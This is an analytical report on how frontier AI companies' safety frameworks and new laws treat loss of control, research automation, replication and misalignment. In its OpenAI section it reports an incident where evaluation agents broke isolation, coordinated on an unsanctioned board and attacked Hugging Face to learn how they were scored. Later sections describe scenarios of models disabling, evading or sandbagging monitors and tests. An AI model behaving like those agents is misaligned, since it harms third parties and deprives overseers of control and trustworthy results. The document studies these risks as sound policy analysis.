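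A doubled pace means one year brings as much progress as two years did before. In Anthropic's example, a developer triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms in a year, for a combined 9-fold gain (3 × 3). Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a doubled pace means an 81-fold gain in one year rather than an 18-fold one.

Once its models cross this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI systems search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or other AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' propensities, and risk reports that outsiders review. All these measures would be useful, but none requires Anthropic to slow down.

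Under its earlier, stricter policy, Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

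It argues that the total risk depends on several developers. If one pauses while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. This is a reasonable argument against an unconditional promise to pause, but every competitor can use it, and if all of them do, none will pause.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first requires three conditions: Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold; there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one; and Anthropic cannot yet make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic will delay if necessary to match them. Neither situation is likely when companies are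 in a close race and keep their work secret.

Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The weakening had already begun by 2025, when Collman and colleagues noted that Anthropic had removed a commitment to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. Of the five companies they examined, only Anthropic had ever made that commitment.

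Anthropic also changed the definition of the research threshold twice in the five months after the rewrite. The July version excludes cases where research would be much slower without AI but its overall pace stays the same. For example, if new ideas became so hard to find that the pace would have halved without AI, but AI kept it at the old level, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because progress might continue at that steady pace instead of accelerating. The change makes sense for detecting runaway improvement, but it makes the threshold less suitable for detecting a loss of human oversight, because AI systems could take over much of the work without the overall pace rising.

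*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that soon after the revisions, on 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. The company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on an expected acceleration.

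The decision had been close for months. In August, Anthropic reported that its leading indicators showed less than a twofold acceleration. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of that report, according to Zinner, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

Anthropic deserves credit for declaring the threshold met based on a forecast, since benchmark results arrive only after the research that produced them. But the company said it was still evaluating what the decision implied, and outsiders cannot see enough of the forecasts to judge them. Anthropic has now reached the point that its policy treats as a major danger, and under that policy the company still decides almost entirely on its own whether to continue.

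### OpenAI's tracked and untracked risks

In April 2025, two months after Meta published its framework, OpenAI replaced the 2023 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI now tracks three categories of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It warns that self-improvement could create new challenges for human control.

A model reaches OpenAI's high threshold for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The critical threshold is fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise this either by a research agent with superhuman ability or by a generation of improvement taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

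Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, high self-improvement ability triggers security controls against theft of the model, and critical ability also requires safeguards during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, notes that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to critical abilities. This is a significant gap because the response to the highest level matters most in an emergency.

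OpenAI moved autonomous replication into a group of "research categories". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes these as emerging risks that are poorly understood or lack good tests. The group also includes sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and bypassing safety mechanisms. OpenAI said it was developing ways to assess these risks but set no thresholds. Its position on autonomous replication had therefore moved closer to Meta's, although OpenAI, unlike Meta, said publicly that it was studying the risk.

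In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz criticized OpenAI for downgrading or excluding important risk areas and warned that the company's list of changes was incomplete.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI tracked a risk if it was plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Four of these criteria closely match Meta's four. The fifth, measurability, if anything made OpenAI's test stricter, yet OpenAI still kept a threshold for AI self-improvement. This is good evidence that Meta's criteria alone did not require it to leave out research automation.

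OpenAI has no tracked category for misalignment, though misalignment affects some of its safeguards. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model with high cyber ability probably needs protections against misalignment before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* with risk tiers for loss of control. The company says it wrote this document to meet specific regulatory obligations.

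The table compares Meta's 2025 framework with the rules the three closed labs had in February 2025 and with later versions: Anthropic's version 3.4, OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's version 3.0.

| Risk | Meta's 2025 framework | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | No threshold; treated deception as a source of error in tests | **February 2025:** no threshold. **Later:** ability to carry out sabotage that makes catastrophe much more likely; leads to published risk assessments | **February 2025:** no threshold. **Later:** no threshold; protections for some models in wide internal use | **February 2025:** two levels of instrumental reasoning; monitoring at the first, response to the second undecided. **Later:** still has misalignment thresholds |
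| Autonomous replication | No threshold | **February 2025:** checkpoint leading to more tests. **Later:** no threshold | **February 2025:** critical ability; no further development without safeguards. **Later:** research category with no threshold | **February 2025:** no threshold, after dropping the 2024 one. **Later:** no threshold |
| AI research automation | No threshold; could raise a cyber or weapons rating | **February 2025:** entry-level research or dramatic acceleration; stronger safeguards. **Later:** replacement of all research staff or doubled progress; logging, security research and outside review | **February 2025:** critical if fully autonomous; no further development without safeguards. **Later:** high and critical thresholds; security controls, then safeguards during development | **February 2025:** substantial acceleration or automation of a whole team; security measures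 and safety review. **Later:** reviews extended to large-scale internal use |

Meta's 2025 framework covered fewer risks than Anthropic's current policy, but it included a stronger commitment to stop development. Meta promised to stop if it could not reduce a critical risk that the framework covered. Counting only the categories therefore makes the closed labs look more cautious than they are.

### What independent comparisons found

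In December 2025, METR examined 12 companies' frameworks, including the 2025 version of Meta's. It identified nine common elements, such as thresholds, security for model parameters, and conditions for halting development. Meta's framework contained all nine, as did those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

Meta's framework was complete in form, but it covered a narrow range of dangers. Six of the 12 frameworks in METR's list covered research automation or self-improvement, and three covered misalignment or loss of control. Only one, from the coding company Magic, named autonomous replication as a separate danger. The frameworks from Meta, G42, Cohere and NVIDIA covered none of these dangers.

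METR's survey did not list misalignment among the risks covered by Anthropic's or OpenAI's framework, although both companies often warned about it. It listed misalignment or loss of control for only three frameworks, those of Google DeepMind, xAI and the South Korean company Naver. METR recorded only whether a framework covered a risk, so a vague paragraph could count as much as a detailed threshold.

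Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the French non-profit SaferAI, scored the same 12 companies. They adapted 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into risk identification, risk analysis, risk reduction and governance. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would have scored 54%.

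| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow practices from other industries. Most companies had no executive in charge of risk, while Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion. The best available practices score lowest in risk analysis, which suggests some of the work is difficult for everyone.

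The Future of Life Institute scored Meta 33% for identifying risks and 25% for covering known ones. These scores predate April 2026, so they apply to the 2025 framework and should not count against its successor. The 33% compares well with the median of 16% that Stelling and colleagues found.

Stelling and colleagues assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and they warn that documents may not reflect what companies do. Their paper also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so Anthropic's top score doesn't show how the weaker promises would score.

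The Future of Life Institute also publishes a broader AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades companies on their conduct as well as their documents. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D. Meta's overall grade reflects much more than its framework, so it is weak evidence of the effect of the omission. The grades for existential safety, which is about preparing for AI that people might be unable to control, are more relevant. No company got higher than a D, so even companies whose frameworks cover loss of control did not convince the reviewers that they were ready for it.

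### Risks that are hard to define

Collman and colleagues argue that companies across the industry habitually leave out poorly understood dangers. They examined Meta's 2025 framework alongside those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. OpenAI's 2023 framework promised tests against the worst case it knew of. Google DeepMind looked for the main foreseeable paths to harm, and Meta promised to deal with the significant risks it identified, so all three approaches depend on someone having thought of the danger.

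Collman and colleagues contrast the AI companies' approach with that of the petroleum industry, where companies distinguish formally documented risks from undocumented ones and investigate accidents and near misses to try to document more of them. Anthropic named highly persuasive AI as a danger it had left out, which Collman and colleagues consider better than omitting it without saying so. By that standard, OpenAI's research categories are also an improvement, though a company can leave a risk in such a category indefinitely.

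Collman and colleagues' argument is strongest for a system that looks for weaknesses. Protecting a house against 99% of the ways it could catch fire removes most of the danger, but one unlocked door out of 100 may be enough for a burglar who can try them all. They think capable AI systems will be more like the burglar, because training rewards them for finding whatever works. Misalignment is therefore a particularly bad risk to leave until it is easier to define. The argument matters less for accidents in which nothing is searching for the gap.

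They also suspect that companies avoid estimating the total risk because an honest figure would alarm investors and governments. The incentive is real, but they offer no evidence from inside the companies that it determined what went into the frameworks. A simpler explanation is that these thresholds are hard to write. Anthropic wanted to include the risk, yet it admits that its research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it revised that threshold twice in 2026.

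Collman and colleagues found another gap in Anthropic's 2025 policy. The policy had standards for deploying models and securing them against theft, but none for training or development, when a model can already do harm. The incident at OpenAI the following year was an example of that danger.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, and less to steal the answers.

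OpenAI had not intended any of this, so the incident was a case of misalignment as well as a security failure. It happened during testing, before the company could use the results to decide on safeguards. A framework that adds safeguards only after measuring a model's abilities offers little protection against harm caused by the testing itself.

The nearest match in OpenAI's framework was the research category for bypassing safety mechanisms, which had no threshold. Several outside experts instead judged the hack against the cyber threshold. They told Fortune (July 2026) that it appeared to show critical ability, the level at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems by itself, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only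 a general goal.

Meta's 2025 framework also contained the rule that mattered most in this case. OpenAI's coverage of self-improvement made little visible difference, and the company had no misalignment threshold.

OpenAI responded on 18 August by announcing stricter isolation and tighter controls on network access and permissions for its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began preparing another version of its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, named Astra as the company's first model at the critical cyber level and described the stronger safeguards for releasing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out isolated research environments and alignment tests before internal use.

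These measures address the right problem, but they came after the break-in. The published threshold may still have helped, because within days of the hack outsiders could hold OpenAI to a specific promise. Critics had no equivalent promise to cite on misalignment. It is debatable whether the pause was broad enough to keep the promise, since eWeek describes it as covering one large planned run.

A company also needs staff with the authority to apply its framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports a Financial Times claim that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, the same month as the hack. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

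Anthropic offers better evidence that written thresholds can change what a company does. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower research threshold, but wrote that crossing it was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. It therefore published a report on the risk of the model committing sabotage, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.6's predecessor. The threshold led Anthropic to investigate and disclose a risk before it was certain that the risk had arrived, though the report did not require the company to hold the model back.

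Companies can also act on risks that their frameworks leave out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which outsiders assessed misalignment risks from AI agents working inside AI companies. Meta took part alongside Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from mid-February to mid-March 2026, several weeks before publishing any rule on loss of control.

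## Laws and codes that require developers to cover loss of control

When Meta published its 2025 framework, no American law required it to keep the promises it made there, as the Center for AI Policy complained at the time. The European Union had passed its AI Act, but the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025. By January 2026, rules in both the EU and California required developers of the most advanced models to address the risk of loss of control, though both let the companies decide how much risk was too much.

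### The EU's Code of Practice

On 10 July 2025, the European AI Office published a Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool, written by independent experts, to help companies show they comply with the Act. Yoshua Bengio, who argued with LeCun about uncontrollable machines in 2019, chaired one of the working groups credited in the code's safety chapter.

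That chapter is for developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. Signatories must look for other risks too, but they must always assess four, which CSET lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A signatory therefore could not use criteria like Meta's to leave out loss of control.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to assess each risk, including loss of control, by writing scenarios of how it could happen, gathering evidence from outside sources, testing the model and estimating the risk. They must compare the result with criteria for acceptable risk that they have already set and justified. If the risk is too high, they must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. They must complete this process before putting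 a model on the market, and carry out lighter tests throughout the model's life, including during development.

Signatories must also estimate when they will first have a model that reaches a higher risk tier than any model they have already built. For example, a company whose models can evade simple monitors might have to estimate when it will have one that can evade its best monitors. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities.

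The Code's preamble invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists do not yet have the data to assess fully. Meta took nearly the opposite approach in 2025, leaving out any danger without a path that testers could simulate. But signatories to the Code choose their own tiers and criteria, so a company could cover loss of control and still set a weak standard for it. The main check is that signatories must give the AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of its confirmation.

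### Meta's refusal and its remaining duties

On 18 July 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that the company would not sign the Code. According to Kroet (2025), Kaplan said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the scope of the AI Act. He also said that Meta shared other businesses' concerns about "over-reach", according to a Reuters report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

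Kaplan's reasons were about regulation in general, not loss of control specifically. His complaint about scope is weak on this subject. In a press release quoted by ASIS International, the Commission named loss of control over a model as a possible systemic risk and said that the Act itself requires developers to assess and mitigate such risks. The preamble to the Act, which became law in 2024, also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, so European legislators had named versions of all three risks before Meta published a framework without them. Kaplan's complaint is more reasonable as an objection to the Code's detailed procedures, such as the forecasts of future risk tiers.

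Meta still had to comply with the Act. The Act's duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models or recall them were due to begin a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* reports that companies that do not sign the Code have to show compliance in another way and may face closer scrutiny.

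The omission from the 2025 framework did not necessarily break European law. The Act requires a company to assess systemic risks, but a company that has not signed the Code does not have to do so in a published safety framework. Meta could have assessed loss of control in documents that only regulators saw.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026).

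*California SB 53* (2025) applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or have started training one that they intend to exceed that total. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

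The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
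- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

Every threat scenario in Meta's 2025 glossary centered on a human actor, while California's definition covers evasion by the model itself, whether or not anyone told it to evade.

The definition is still narrow. If an escaped model caused ten separate accidents that each killed 40 people, none would be large enough to count on its own. A slow handover of decisions to AI systems would probably not count either, because the harm would be hard to trace to one incident. The definition also does not mention AI research automation.

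The rules on reporting incidents are wider in that developers must tell the state within 15 days of discovering that a model has used deception to subvert their controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This applies even if nobody has been hurt, but not if the deception happened in a test designed to provoke it. In its 2025 framework, Meta treated deception only as a possible cause of unreliable test results.

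SB 53 covers only models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that more efficient methods could produce riskier models below that threshold. One of the clearest demonstrations of self-replication so far came from a small open-weight model that copied itself across four machines in 2026. Its training almost certainly used far less compute than the threshold, so SB 53 would not apply to it.

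California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue and a much smaller share of Meta's. Violations include failing to publish a compliant framework, making false statements about it, and failing to follow it. A company's safety promises are therefore no longer purely voluntary, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

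Penalising companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic dealt with this by writing a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The new framework, published on 19 December 2025, covered loss of control among other risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

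### Testing the 2025 framework against SB 53

SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they approach ten subjects. Meta wrote its 2025 framework almost eight months before California enacted the law, so comparing the framework with the law shows how much Meta would have had to add to comply, but not whether it did anything wrong in 2025.

| What the framework must describe | What Meta's 2025 framework contained | Result |
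|---|---|---|
| Use of national and international standards and industry best practice | Cited the Seoul commitments and contact with other companies, but no technical standards | Partly met |
| Thresholds for catastrophic risk | Thresholds for cyber, chemical and biological misuse, but none for evading control or for radiological and nuclear weapons | Partly met |
| Safeguards based on the risk assessments | Measures for each threshold, and so only for the same risks | Partly met |
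| Review before release or extensive internal use | Leaders reviewed the remaining risk before release, but the rule for internal use was unclear | Partly met |
| Use of third parties | Outside experts joined workshops, simulated attacks and judgements of risk where Meta thought it appropriate | Met |
| Updates to the framework | Expected updates and one trigger for them, but no review date and no test for when a model has changed substantially | Partly met |
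| Security of unreleased parameters | Restricted access and protection against hacking and theft | Met |
| Response to critical safety incidents | No procedure | Missing |
| Internal governance | A review process with approval by senior staff | Met |
| Risks from internal use, including models that circumvent oversight | Tests of safeguards on unreleased models, but nothing about circumventing oversight | Largely missing |

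On this reading, Meta's framework met three requirements, partly met five, and lacked all or most of two. A lenient reader could give it a higher score, because the law requires a company only to describe how it "approaches" each subject and sets no standard for the approach. Such a reader might also argue that the law does not expressly require a threshold for each kind of catastrophic risk.

That argument does not work for the last requirement, which specifically mentions models that circumvent oversight. Even a brief statement would have partly met it, but Meta's 2025 framework had none. The gap came from the omission that critics had objected to in February 2025.

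Meta does not appear to have filled this gap before April 2026. It lists no version of its framework between 3 February 2025 and 7 April 2026, and there is no sign that it published a separate document for SB 53 in that time. The 2025 text therefore seems to have been its only public framework for the law's first three months.

That is not enough to show that Meta broke the law, because the law may not have applied to Meta yet. Brookings names Meta as one of the companies the law covers, but also claims that no existing model came near the compute threshold. These statements are hard to reconcile, since the law covers only companies that have at least started training a model that large. The Carnegie Endowment reported in October 2025 that outside analysts thought a few models had passed the threshold, including some from OpenAI and xAI, and that other major developers would probably follow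 soon. Meta might have started a large enough training run before January 2026, or only later. Establishing a breach would require knowing when that run began and whether Meta had published anything else.

### Legal wording in the 2026 framework

Meta's 2026 framework contains several phrases and procedures that closely resemble SB 53 or the EU Code. None of them was in the 2025 text.

| Subject | Law or code | Meta's 2026 framework |
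|---|---|---|
| Size of model | SB 53: more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | At least 10²⁶ operations, with the same additions and almost the same wording |
| Whistleblowing | SB 53: "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" | The same ten words |
| AI acting alone | SB 53: "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", about cyberattacks and serious crimes | The same phrase, about AI that controls physical machinery |
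| Internal use | SB 53: summaries of risk assessments go to a state office, normally every three months | Summaries go to "relevant authorities" as appropriate |
| Reviewing the framework | EU Code: every 12 months, or sooner if there are reasonable grounds to think its adequacy or the company's adherence has been "materially undermined" | The same test in nearly the same words |

So many matches make it very likely that Meta's staff drew on SB 53 and the EU Code, or on documents derived from them. A single match could be a coincidence, since American federal whistleblower law, for example, has long used a similar phrase about danger to public health, with the two adjectives reversed. Meta has not said that it used these sources, so this is an inference from the wording. If it is right, Meta borrowed from a code it had refused to sign nine months earlier.

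Meta also changed its main test for a dangerous model, from whether it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario to whether it would "substantially contribute" to one. Meta defines the new phrase as being "a material factor" in the outcome, which is close to "materially contribute" in California's SB 53. Meta's revised "net new" criterion also resembles SB 53, which excludes risks from information that people can already get from a source other than an AI model of this kind. Meta's new baseline likewise leaves out general-purpose AI.

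The evidence that these laws led Meta to add loss of control is weaker. Most of the close matches are in administrative passages, and Meta's definition of loss of control does not use California's phrase about evading control. The nearest parallel is that Meta describes scenarios in which AI disables or evades its monitors, and the statute refers to circumventing oversight, but researchers had discussed that danger for years.

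The subjects Meta added are better evidence. Both the EU Code and SB 53 cover loss of control and radiological and nuclear threats. Meta added all of these in 2026, though it listed radiological and nuclear threats only as needing more study. The timing also fits, because the revision came three months after SB 53 took effect and four months before the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) links the fuller frameworks from Meta and four other companies to approaching American and European deadlines.

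Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which announced the revision, mentions no law and presents the changes as a response to more capable models. Legal pressure probably affected the revision's form and may have affected its timing, but more capable agents and new leadership could also have led Meta to include loss of control.

### New York and the White House

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version required large developers to report certain incidents if they showed an increased risk of critical harm. The incidents included a model acting autonomously in ways its user had not requested and the escape of a model's parameters. The governor signed the bill in December after agreeing on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law.

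Meta opposed the RAISE Act through Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and another industry group, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* reports that Meta signalled mild support for California's SB 53 but warned that a patchwork of state rules could hamper innovation. Meta also lobbied for federal rules that would override state ones. As with the EU Code, its known objections were about regulation in general, not about having to cover loss of control.

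The White House accord, signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for carrying it out, according to Reuters. Meta and five other companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The reported deadlines cover staffing, audits and internal controls, and do not mention loss of control. Outside auditors could still improve how Meta handles that risk if they have enough access to see how it uses its models internally.

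## What Meta added in 2026 and what it still leaves out

Meta's first rules on loss of control, in its April 2026 framework, focus on what it calls control mechanisms, the technical and organisational measures that let people direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. Meta explains that in its own research, many routes to loss of control involved failures of the same few mechanisms. It concentrated on two of them, understanding a model before deployment and overseeing it in operation.

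### Two outcomes and four scenarios

| Outcome | Threat scenario | Abilities that would enable it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment | AI development speeds up until new capabilities and behaviours appear faster than the company can test for them | Reliably doing an AI researcher's tasks without help |
| Loss of the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment | Test results consistently fail to predict how the model behaves in use | Recognising a test and its purpose, and adapting to look compliant |
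| Loss of the ability to monitor a model in operation | The model disables or corrupts its monitors | Recognising monitoring and interfering with it |
| Loss of the ability to monitor a model in operation | The model evades its monitors by adapting its behaviour | Recognising monitoring and appearing to follow the rules |

Accelerating development could happen without a criminal or a misaligned model. In the other three scenarios, deception is a danger in itself. If Meta's staff caught a model hiding its knowledge of biology, this would now count as evidence that Meta was losing the ability to evaluate its models, as well as a scoring error.

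Meta separates disabling a monitor from evading one because the two call for different safeguards. Protecting the monitoring software against tampering does not stop a model from hiding what it is doing.

None of this explains why a model would try to escape oversight. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) assumes, for threat modelling, that the model has misaligned objectives, and then examines whether it could act on them. Google DeepMind took much the same approach in February 2025.

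### From simple tests to realistic ones

Meta tests for loss of control in two stages. The first is a "capability checkpoint" of fairly simple tasks. For research automation, the example is whether a model can reliably complete software tasks that would take an experienced professional two hours or more. For evaluation, testers encourage a model to change its performance on important tests and compare the results with a control. For monitoring, they check whether the model can carry out a main task and a conflicting side task together without doing much worse at the main one.

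A model that reaches none of the checkpoints is rated moderate or lower and gets no specific safeguards. A model that reaches any one of them goes through harder evaluations. This partly answers the Center for AI Policy's complaint that in 2025 Meta tested for all of a scenario's enabling capabilities at once.

In the harder evaluations, Meta's example for research automation tests whether a model can do work representative of a senior research engineer improving AI at Meta. The others test whether a model can consistently recognise evaluations or monitoring and evade them undetected. For these abilities, Meta also counts the test as met if it cannot rule the ability out with reasonable confidence. This improves on the 2025 approach, in which a hidden ability could not be distinguished from a missing one.

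But the checkpoint has no such provision. A model that hid its abilities well enough in the simple tests would never reach the stage where Meta's doubts count against it. Hiding coding ability would be hard, because staff who use the model every day would notice that it writes better code than its scores suggest. It would be easier to hide abilities that nobody normally asks a model to use.

Two hours is also a low threshold now. When Meta released its Muse Wonder models in October 2026, it said it had trained them on long-running tasks and tested them on long software projects (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). A low threshold is fine for a checkpoint, which should catch too many models rather than too few, but it means that Meta must rely mostly on the harder evaluations to distinguish between models.

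The two bars are far apart. A model that can do everything a junior engineer does but lacks a senior engineer's judgement would reach the checkpoint. It could still be rated moderate risk, even if Meta relied on it for most of its routine research. Anthropic's policy in early 2025 had a threshold for roughly this level of capability.

### Measuring whether progress is accelerating

A model can also count as automating research if its work results in AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Meta explains in a footnote how it would recognise this. Within 18 months, the model would have to saturate at least two of the latest benchmarks in each of several fields, such as mathematics, scientific knowledge and agent tasks. It would have to saturate each benchmark within six months of the benchmark's publication, scoring so high that the test no longer separates good models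 from better ones.

For example, suppose a mathematics benchmark comes out in January 2027 and Meta's model saturates it by June. A harder one comes out in January 2028, and a newer model saturates that by June as well. If the same happened in the other fields, Meta could conclude in June 2028 that progress was accelerating, 17 months after the first benchmark came out. If two benchmarks came out at the same time, it could reach that conclusion within six months.

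This measure's main advantage is that outsiders can check much of it from public results, whereas Anthropic's measure of its own pace depends on internal data. Its disadvantage is that it depends on how people write the benchmarks. A very hard test might last three years even if research had doubled in speed, while a carelessly written one might last three weeks.

It also depends on when Meta has a new model to test. *Life After Llama* describes Muse Spark as the company's first AI model in a year. During a gap like that, other companies' models could saturate a newly released benchmark before Meta had a model that could do so in time. The measure would then miss an acceleration that was obvious outside Meta.

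### Limits on what a model tends to do

Meta also tests models' propensities, because a model that can escape oversight is not necessarily likely to do so. It gives two examples of limits for models that have reached certain checkpoints. A model should score at least 40% on MASK, which tests whether it stays honest under pressure to lie. It should score at most 50% on Agentic Misalignment, which measures how often an AI agent takes harmful actions to serve its goal or to avoid replacement or shutdown.

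These limits are lenient. A model could act harmfully in nearly half of the Agentic Misalignment tests and still pass. The tests put models under pressure, so such a model would behave far better in ordinary use. Still, two competing models in Meta's July comparison scored 0%. Muse Spark 1.0, the first model Meta released under the framework, scored 47.7%. Meta published the framework and released the model at almost the same time, so its staff may well have known the score when they set the limit, though there is no evidence that they chose the limit to fit the score.

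It is also unclear what happens when a model fails to meet the limits. Meta calls them part of its criteria for accepting risk, but says propensity results will "inform" an overall judgement alongside other factors. It says the numbers may change as its methods mature.

### What would follow from a high rating

If the harder evaluations show that a model could substantially contribute to a scenario, Meta does further threat modelling and prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It then decides whether the model poses high or critical risk.

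The published safeguards are much less developed than the tests. For biological weapons, Meta's example of an adequate standard is that a model refuses or safely answers at least 80% of the questions in a particular benchmark, and at least 40% under all the attacks in a typical set. For loss of control, Meta instead lists work it will do: expand its detection systems, prepare safety cases in advance, research ways to keep models monitorable, and track how much autonomous research speeds up progress.

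All of that is worth doing, but outsiders still can't tell what evidence would bring a model back down to moderate risk. Stelling and colleagues found the same weakness across the industry in 2025. If Meta applied its rule literally, a model that reached the high threshold tomorrow would have to wait until the company had developed safeguards and shown that they worked.

### How loss of control fits the old criteria

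Meta kept the four criteria from 2025, and its two new outcomes meet some of them more easily than others. Testers can simulate a model evading a monitor, so the outcomes are plausible in Meta's sense. They are also net new, because losing control of a general-purpose AI system is possible only if such a system exists.

They meet the "catastrophic" criterion only because Meta assumes that a failed control mechanism would eventually lead to disaster. Meta explains in another footnote that an AI system beyond human control could not realistically be expected to perform as intended forever.

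This is a bold assumption, since most software that stops working as intended causes no catastrophe. It is more reasonable for powerful systems that nobody can correct, and a cautious company should probably plan as if it were true.

The requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable fits least well. If Meta found that its tests no longer predicted how models behave, it could stop deploying models and write better tests. The failure becomes irremediable only if the company doesn't notice it or carries on anyway. Meta's outcomes therefore meet this criterion only because of what they might lead to.

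The criteria do not explain the omission, because Meta could have read them just as loosely in February 2025. Meta's one good defence is that the tests have improved. Its July 2026 report relies on MASK, Agentic Misalignment, a test of hidden side tasks called SHADE-Arena, and two sets of challenges on stealth and situational awareness. The report dates all of them to 2025, so Meta, which wanted something measurable, had few ready-made tests to choose from when it wrote its first framework.

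### Where the omitted risks stand now

| Risk | Place in the 2026 framework | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Third risk area, alongside cyber and chemical and biological risks | Yes, for failures of evaluation and monitoring |
| AI research automation | Enabling capability for losing the ability to evaluate models | Only as part of loss of control |
| Autonomous replication and self-exfiltration | Emerging risk, under loss of containment | No |
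| Gradual loss of human oversight | Emerging risk | No |
| Misalignment | Assumed in threat modelling; propensity tests with example limits | No separate one |

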